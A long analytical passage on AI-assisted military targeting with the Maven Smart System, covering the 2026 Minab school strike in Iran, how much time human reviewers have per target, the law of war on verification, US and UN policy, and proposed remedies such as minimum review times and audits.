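The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence, target recommendations and strike orders in one interface. On the first morning, missiles that were almost certainly American hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years.

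### From detection to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The fullest public account of the resulting software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The paper draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

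Maven collects data from many sources. US Central Command (Centcom), which directs US forces in the Middle East, was using 179 in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. When an operator selects one, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the operator can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator then orders the strike and watches the result without switching to another program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

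Distance, fuel and time are reasons for sending one aircraft rather than another, but they don't help the operator judge whether the object in the yellow box is military. For that, the operator depends on the label and any intelligence they choose to open. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has reportedly improved a great deal since then, but there are no newer public figures.

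### What language models add

A language model can take in thousands of the labels that image recognition produces, along with written reports, and answer an analyst's questions in sentences. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can find patterns in detections over time, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's tools also let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. In a 2023 demonstration of planned features, set in an invented scenario, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several proposed actions and moves one forward in the same window.

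*Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that Maven was using Anthropic's Claude when the war began, and that the Pentagon was then trying to remove the model in a dispute that later went to court.

With such a model, an analyst could presumably ask why a site is on a target list and get a paragraph in reply. A 120-word answer takes 30 seconds to read and might save an hour of opening files. The analyst then has to trust that the model picked out the passages that matter and that the files are current.

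### How much faster

Manson reported in 2024 that an operator could sign off 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, or enough time to read 180 words instead of 480. The operator probably spent some of the two minutes finding information, so may have lost less than 75 seconds of reading time per target.

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, where the data are messier and the people in the images are real.

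An anonymous NGA official gave Manson a third estimate, that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and language models make it a further five times faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a stronger claim, that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

None of these figures comes with a count of mistakes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That may be true of much of the work, but measurements of speed can't show whether rigour was maintained.

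### The case for speed

Maven's supporters argue that the software gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The volume of data also makes some automation unavoidable, because analysts cannot notice a detail such as a playground in pictures they never open. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its pictures. At that rate Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up, and the US military collects far more data than Maxar does.

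Whether the saved time goes into judgement depends on what commanders do with it. Suppose that a target used to take 100 minutes of staff time, 97 for gathering data and three for analysis, and that the number of staff stays the same:

time for analysis = 100 ÷ speed-up − time still spent gathering

If the team works ten times faster, each target gets ten minutes. If the software does nearly all of the gathering, analysts can spend three times as long on analysis as before and still handle ten times as many targets, so the supporters' argument holds at this speed. But if the team works 50 times faster, the NGA official's combined figure, each target gets two minutes. That is less than the three minutes of analysis it got before, even if gathering now takes no time. Analysis time per target falls below its old level once the speed-up passes about 33 times.

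Cutting the staff from 2,000 to 20 for the same output goes well beyond that point, since it leaves one minute per target. The calculation is rough, because Cukor was giving an impression in an interview and many of the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell were probably not analysts. But it shows that removing the drudgery alone cannot explain the largest speed-ups. Some of the gain has to come from less analysis, or from the software now doing some of the analysts' work.

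### A thousand targets in a day

According to CSIS, the first day's total in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. Ten minutes' review for each of 1,000 targets comes to 167 hours of work:

1,000 × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 167 person-hours

167 ÷ 24 ≈ 7 reviewers on duty round the clock

With eight-hour shifts, that means 21 people, about as many as the whole cell in the Army's exercises. The table gives the same calculation for other review times.

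| Time per target | Words an average reader can read | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 180 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 480 | 33 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 2,400 | 167 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 14,400 | 1,000 | 42 |

A military the size of the United States' could have spent even an hour on each target if it had enough trained people, but they may have been hard to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, has described targeting as a career field that withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

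Many of the targets were ready before the war, so the strike rate can't show how long anyone spent on them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Centcom maintains a target list that US officials have built up over decades, and that military lawyers examine it. Seven reviewers working eight-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 entries in three days. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack.

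Targets struck later in the war probably received less preparation. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month. That is roughly 400 a day after the first day. By July, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

In March, Cooper had praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". This is Boyd's argument about tempo, but it does not apply to targets such as buildings, which cannot react. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He also called the time that operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

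### The school in Minab

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard navy base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, lists other visible changes: the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The school had been online for years and was included in a list of Iranian businesses. In a picture from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the yard.

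The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies data on potential targets, still classified the building as part of the base, and Centcom officers used that classification when they prepared the strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iranian missiles and to China and North Korea.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

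The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. Just Security counts three hits. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. The Associated Press (2026) refers only to at least one US missile. If the principal had time to call parents, someone watching live video may have had time to stop the later missiles. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone was watching, or whether those missiles could still have changed course.

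Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to nearly 200. O'Connor gives the lowest figure, which includes 120 children. Just Security and Michigan Public (2026) both give at least 165, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The highest figure comes from Yuan's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

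### The warnings and the optional check

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that the databases had displayed warnings that information on Iranian targets was out of date. This would mean that at least some of the people who approved the strike had reason to doubt the record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which officers develop targets. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency".

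According to Yuan, who also draws on CNN, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly just before the war and in its first weeks. Analysts did not have time to update every entry, so they started with missile sites, aircraft and other targets that could move or threaten US forces directly. Fixed, less important sites had to wait, and some entries were ten years old when the bombing began.

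It was sensible to update the dangerous targets first, but a mistake to strike the others without updating them. A missile launcher may fire within the hour, so the threat sets the deadline, but the naval base in Minab would still have been there a week later. The United States and Israel had also chosen the day the war began. The tempo for this target was therefore almost entirely their choice, and commanders could have held back every entry that no one had updated.

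US doctrine addresses this problem through target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone ordered it for the school. A source quoted in The Intercept (2026) said that proper checking involves comparing the target with other intelligence and looking at it, and at any civilians nearby, as close to real time as possible. Someone who opened a recent picture of the school would have needed only moments to see the playground.

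Albergotti's sources said in March that reviewers would also have gone over the targets 24 to 48 hours beforehand, and could have sent anything odd to software that compares old and new images. The sources argued that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect this building. Later reports of alerts make that argument much weaker for the commanders, although the reviewers may not have seen the alerts.

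Lawyers did not necessarily add an independent check. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same DIA classification would not have exposed the error.

### Whether AI played a part

Accounts differ on AI's role in the targeting, partly because they define that role differently. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. The sources said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site that planners had chosen in advance. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. In late November, O'Connor listed over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings.

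The wrong classification was almost certainly a human error, since the building had belonged to the base and nobody corrected the entry. Mistakes of this kind are older than Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists Minab after two other US strikes on civilians, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and one on misidentified people there in 2021.

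Software could still have contributed in two ways. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the DIA's old classification without checking it, the system may have passed on the error with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Software could also have contributed by letting planners strike more targets. If they could have struck only about 100 on the first day, as CSIS's comparison implies, a low-priority naval building might not have been among them, and analysts would have had longer to update its entry. This is conjecture, because how commanders ranked the targets is not public.

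Investigators may never be able to settle the question from records. When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked about US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said they could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. Investigators would need a log of what the software displayed, to whom and when, much like the tapes from the Vincennes.

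### The inquiry

Within a week of the strike, military analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Michigan Public reported in March that a formal investigation would follow, and that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. An officer from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted findings in April. On 19 May Cooper said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

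In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said that month that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had not published one by late November.

Cohen's sources also said that the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not started by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The same sources said Centcom let only a handful of officers see the interview findings, although commanders still ordering strikes in Iran could have used them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone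 checks the answer afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

### A fluent reason from the same record

Suppose a reviewer had asked Maven's language model why the building was a target. It might have replied, "Part of Revolutionary Guard naval compound; Defense Intelligence Agency lists it as military; no civilians recorded." This invented reply takes four seconds to read. Every clause would match the database, but the reviewer would learn nothing about the building's condition or use in 2026. A longer reply, with a paragraph on the Guard's navy and its role in the Strait of Hormuz, would take a minute or two to read and sound more authoritative without adding any evidence about the building.

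The students in the Australian vehicle experiments had a better chance of catching an error than this reviewer did, because the contrary evidence was on the screen in front of them. The reviewer would have had to look for such evidence in another tool, in commercial satellite pictures and on the internet.

Five more words, "latest picture seven years old", would have pointed to the weakness. But the databases already carried such warnings, and the commanders bypassed them. If many of the Iranian entries had the same warning, it did little to distinguish the school from a base that had not changed. A commander in a hurry could have treated it as a formality. A specific reason, such as "map lists an elementary school at this address; new wall and separate entrance since 2013", would have been harder to dismiss. It also takes about four seconds to read, but the software would have needed data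 from outside the target database to write it.

### A check against fresh pictures

Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically. The Decoder describes a proposal for software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it. That argument holds only for software that someone has connected to those sources and set up to look for civilians. The software would also have needed access to the 2019 note to use it.

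An automatic check would also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings, and that the check catches eight of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 990:

targets flagged = 8 + 0.05 × 990 ≈ 58

Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target need less than ten hours for the 58 flagged ones, compared with 167 for the full list. The check leaves two civilian buildings unflagged. If it flagged half of the unchanged targets, reviewers would have about 500 cases and 84 hours of work, and commanders in a hurry would still have the same reason to bypass it.

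Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Companies may now be more willing to offer them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection.

The Pentagon could also turn the warning into a lock, so that Maven would not pass a fixed target to strike planning until a named person had opened a recent picture of it. Checking 1,000 targets at two minutes each would take about 33 hours of work, which two people on duty could do in a day. A commander could still override the lock, but only for one target at a time and with a written reason.

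## 1977 to 2026: what law and policy say about time for review

A commander who orders a strike without checking a recent picture of the target may already be breaking the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. But the legal researcher Natali Gbele points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

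### How time affects the duty

"Feasible" means practicable or possible at the time and in the circumstances of the attack. According to Gbele, what is feasible depends on the information available, the time for verification and the technical means. No fixed list of checks applies to every strike. An officer with 90 seconds before a missile arrives may only have time to read an altitude twice and repeat an IFF query. A planner with three weeks can order new satellite images, search public maps and ask another agency, so the planner must do far more under the same rule.

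Commanders who strike from a distance usually depend on intelligence that other people have collected, but they remain responsible for assessing how reliable it is. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a report to the prosecutor of the international tribunal for that country concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and must make sure that their forces use the available technical means to identify targets. But the report advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because another agency had given them wrong information.

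Gbele argues that commanders who use AI must now verify the software's reliability as well as the target. Having a human make the decision is not enough if unvalidated software has produced or filtered what that person sees. No officer could test a target-recommendation program in the minutes before a strike, so the people who buy and set up the software have to take on this part of the duty.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo argues that if planners fed a targeting platform outdated data, the failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Such platforms can flag how old their data are and prompt users to make further checks. A violation of this duty is not automatically a war crime, but a gross failure to verify can serve as evidence that someone intended to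 attack civilians or knowingly accepted the risk.

### Whether a force can plead a shortage it created

Article 57 does not mention who caused a shortage of time, so it is open to dispute whether a force that chose to work quickly can later argue that it had no time for a proper check.

One argument for accepting this plea is that, under a 1980 UN protocol on incendiary weapons, which precautions are feasible depends on all the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Speed can be a military consideration. An attacker that strikes 1,000 targets at once may catch aircraft on the ground and missile launchers in storage, and leaves the enemy less time to hit back. Even a fixed building may be worth more as a target on the first day, before the people inside leave. Commanders also need some freedom to decide where to use their analysts.

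On the other side, Article 57 binds the people who plan an attack, and they decide when it starts, how many targets it includes and how many people review them. In the earlier example of four reviewers, raising the number of recommendations from 600 to 3,000 cut the time for each from 288 seconds to 58. If the shorter time counts as an excuse, a state could reduce the care it legally owes civilians by four-fifths simply by buying software that produces more targets.

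The legal outcome depends heavily on whether a court judges what was feasible at the moment of approval or at the planning stage. A reviewer with 58 seconds may have done everything possible in that time, but the commander could have planned to send that reviewer a shorter list. The reviewer might then be blameless even though the force had broken the rule.

A sensible test would be to ask what the force would have lost by waiting to verify that particular target. A mobile launcher might have escaped and killed people in a later attack. With a building, the force might have lost surprise, but an attacker that chooses when the war begins can check fixed targets beforehand. Gbele notes that accounts of the Minab strike attribute the lack of fresh verification to the fast-moving start of the campaign. She also cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from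 public sources, which suggests that the military could have done so too. One weakness of the test is that only the attacker knows how much military advantage it expected to lose, and it has an interest in giving a high estimate.

The Pentagon presents much of its speed as its own achievement. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, its AI chief, Stanley (2026), credited greater use of AI with cutting the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region. This makes it harder to blame the enemy when reviews are short. But the time saved may previously have been spent copying data between systems rather than checking targets.

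### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum review time.

It does limit how long the weapon may act. A weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. A drone with permission to search for an hour would have to stop when the hour was up, even if the officer who gave permission had thought about it for only five seconds.

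Some of the directive's other rules affect how quickly an operator can read a display. The display must be readily understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status. A line reporting that the IFF had failed five times in five hours would give such feedback.

The directive also normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. It exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and it selects objects, not people, as targets. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the requirement for appropriate human judgement still applies.

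The directive applies only to weapon systems, so most decision support falls outside it. Software that recommends a building as a target but leaves the strike to a person would probably not count as a weapon system, although its recommendation may determine what the weapon hits. The directive also excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, where machines act fastest.

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the directive should also cover targeting software. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. But an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has intervened, so even this wider definition would leave out a system like the one officers described in Gaza. Bondar and Mande mainly want to bring accountability to software that will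 soon act alone, and also want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. Distinguishing them matters for review time because a ten-minute minimum might suit a program that suggests buildings as targets but would make a ship's defensive gun useless. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one kind of military AI may not apply to another, so rules should name the kind of system they cover.

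On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports similar concerns among other Democrats in Congress.

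Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI from January 2026 "apparently" removed the requirement for operators to be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. Human Rights Watch campaigns against autonomous weapons, and its wording leaves the memo's effect uncertain.

### The Red Cross and the United Nations

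In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use. It also recommended that people be able to supervise these weapons effectively and intervene or switch them off in time. How much time that allows depends on the weapon's speed, and the recommendation does not guarantee operators a minimum period for reading the machine's reasons.

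These limits concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. The organisation's general position on decision-support software is that it should support human judgement and not replace it. That implies people need time to think but doesn't specify how much.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has a similar standard. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase means the required judgement and control can differ between a missile and a warehouse, but it also lets each government decide that its own context allows only a few seconds for review.

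The group's draft text combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasises the role of people in the use of force. On 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty called this structure a valuable framework in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

In 2023 governments gave the group a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature, for a review conference in 2026. The mandate sets no minimum time for human review and leaves open whether any rules would be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures.

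The mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so a program that only recommends targets would again fall largely outside it. The UN has discussed such programs separately in informal exchanges, which can help prepare rules but do not create them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the exchanges held in June, covers the use of AI to choose targets and weapons and to judge the risk to civilians.

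### Congress and the value of approval

US senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them and finds that nearly all require some form of human control. None comprehensively defines that control, and the bills don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

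Some of the bills would still affect review. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Senator Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether an output complies with the law, and the military to test systems in realistic settings with civilians present. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained people. That proof would be more useful if the trials gave those people the deadlines and workload they would have in war.

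Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing for that day with five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, investigates human rights but cannot pass legislation. Its notice covered decision support as well as autonomous targeting, a wider scope than that of Directive 3000.09.

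None of the listed witnesses represented the Pentagon, but their warning fits the experiments in which people under time pressure accepted more wrong advice, even though they were free to reject it. Approval can still be useful. A person with ten minutes, a second source and permission to say no has much more control than one with 20 seconds and a quota.

### Four ways to make room for review

Governments and armed forces could slow decisions down, shorten the machine's reasons, make decisions beforehand or review them afterwards. The table shows where each remedy can work.

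| Remedy | Under a threat-imposed deadline | At a chosen tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | No, because the wait uses up the decision window | Yes |
| Shorten the rationale | Yes, if the crew can check it in seconds | Yes, though people can often read more |
| Decide beforehand | Yes | Yes, but someone must still verify each target |
| Review afterwards | Helps only with later engagements | Yes, if findings arrive while strikes continue |

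### Slowing down

A commander could set a minimum review time, or cap the number of targets that one person may approve in a shift. This would deal with the cause of the problem, because no explanation can help a reviewer who has no time to read it. It would also tie the number of strikes to the number of trained people. The cap follows from the minimum:

targets per reviewer = time spent reviewing ÷ minimum time per target

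Someone who reviews targets for six hours of an eight-hour shift, and spends at least ten minutes on each, can handle at most 36 per shift. In a court filing that Just Security quotes, the Pentagon's AI chief described the use of more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours in Iran. That is 500 targets a day. Reviewing them would take 14 people working one shift each, or 84 if the minimum were an hour per target. Both numbers are small for the US military, although training that many qualified reviewers might take years.

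The main objection to a minimum review time is that a person can wait ten minutes without checking anything. The minimum would therefore work better alongside a required task, such as opening a recent picture or naming a second source. Forcing people to think can also make them reject more correct advice, so some of the extra time would go to restoring targets that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

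Some targets also disappear quickly. If a launcher stays in place for eight minutes, a ten-minute minimum for review would let it escape. The rule would need an exemption for urgent targets, and officers under pressure might call every target urgent. Commanders could catch some misuse of the exemption by comparing the time of approval with the time of the strike. If officers skipped the wait for an "urgent" building and then bombed it seven hours later, they had time for a longer review.

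A minimum review time would be unsuitable for an incoming missile, whatever exemptions it included, because an officer with 90 seconds to decide can't spend ten minutes on review.

### Shortening the rationale

In the last few seconds, a display can give the crew one fact to check. "Climbing; civil code; no military reply" takes a second and a half to read, half the three seconds that officers in the Navy's tests spent on an average look. Checking such a line is much easier than doing the whole task, as it was in the harder mazes.

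But someone has to choose the fact in advance. "No IFF reply" would have misled the Gettysburg's crew, and "part of naval compound" would have repeated an outdated record for the Minab school. The few words available therefore have to include the state of the equipment or the date of the record.

This remedy can work when a threat sets the deadline, but only if the crew can check the fact independently. When commanders choose the tempo, a short rationale can help a reviewer start in the right place. But a commander may see that people can read it in five seconds and allow only five seconds for the whole review.

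### Deciding beforehand

Planners can take weeks to decide where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. They can read long explanations, run tests and consult lawyers before anyone is in danger. When software acts in milliseconds, the limits planners set in advance may be the only human decisions that affect an individual action.

Directive 3000.09 already requires engagements to stay within the intended time and area. Such limits also fit mission command, because a commander's intent, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, includes constraints as well as a purpose. A program could in principle work within the same limits as a subordinate does.

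Narrow limits can prevent mistakes without making the software more accurate. Suppose that ten friendly or civil aircraft cross a defended area each hour, and that the software wrongly engages one in 1,000 of them when nobody intervenes:

expected mistakes = aircraft per hour × hours active × error rate

If the weapon covers the whole area for a day, the expected number of mistakes is 10 × 24 × 0.001 = 0.24, or about one every four days. If it covers only a quarter of the area for two hours, and the traffic is evenly spread, the number is 2.5 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.005, which is 48 times fewer. But the crew would have to defend the rest of the area in another way, perhaps by approving each engagement.

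Limits are only as good as the planners' knowledge when they set them. An airliner may take off 27 minutes late, or a building on the list may have become a school. Planners may also write broad limits to avoid asking for more permission later. An expiry date would force someone to review the limits. That date should come sooner for more dangerous weapons and for areas that change more.

This approach suits threat-imposed deadlines better than the others, because the crew can use the result immediately. When the military chooses the tempo, the approach can keep whole categories of target off a list, but it cannot verify each remaining target. Gbele stresses that every strike needs its own verification. For example, a rule that allows attacks on naval buildings does not establish that a particular building still belongs to the navy.

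### Reviewing afterwards

Auditors don't face the time pressure of an incoming missile, so they can read every log, interview everyone involved and compare hundreds of decisions. They can discover that one team approves everything in ten seconds or that a type of rationale is often wrong. The next crew can also learn from their findings how far to trust a confidence score of 87. Bo writes that better decision logs and audit trails could help investigators and wider efforts to hold people accountable.

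Auditors would not have to examine every strike. Suppose that 2 per cent of a unit's strikes hit the wrong target. The number they need to pick at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake follows from:

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 149

If each case takes ten hours, the audit needs 1,490 hours of work, which 38 people could do in a 40-hour week. This assumes the auditors recognise every mistake they examine. After an air strike, they may have no access to the site and may not know who was in the building.

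An audit cannot help the people killed in the strike it examines. It can protect others only if the military completes it quickly and acts on it. Just Security warns that the volume of AI-assisted strikes may strain after-action reviews, whose resources the Trump administration has cut significantly. Secrecy can also keep the findings from the officers who need them.

Even when the threat sets the deadline, an audit afterward can improve the equipment, limits and training for the next engagement. In 2003, 11 days passed between the two fatal Patriot shootdowns. A quick review of the first could have warned crews not to trust the system's labels so readily, though it probably would not have revealed the false radar track that may have caused the second. Auditors have more chances to find a pattern in a long targeting campaign. With weekly results, a commander could raise the threshold, remove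 a bad source or give reviewers more time before approving the next list.
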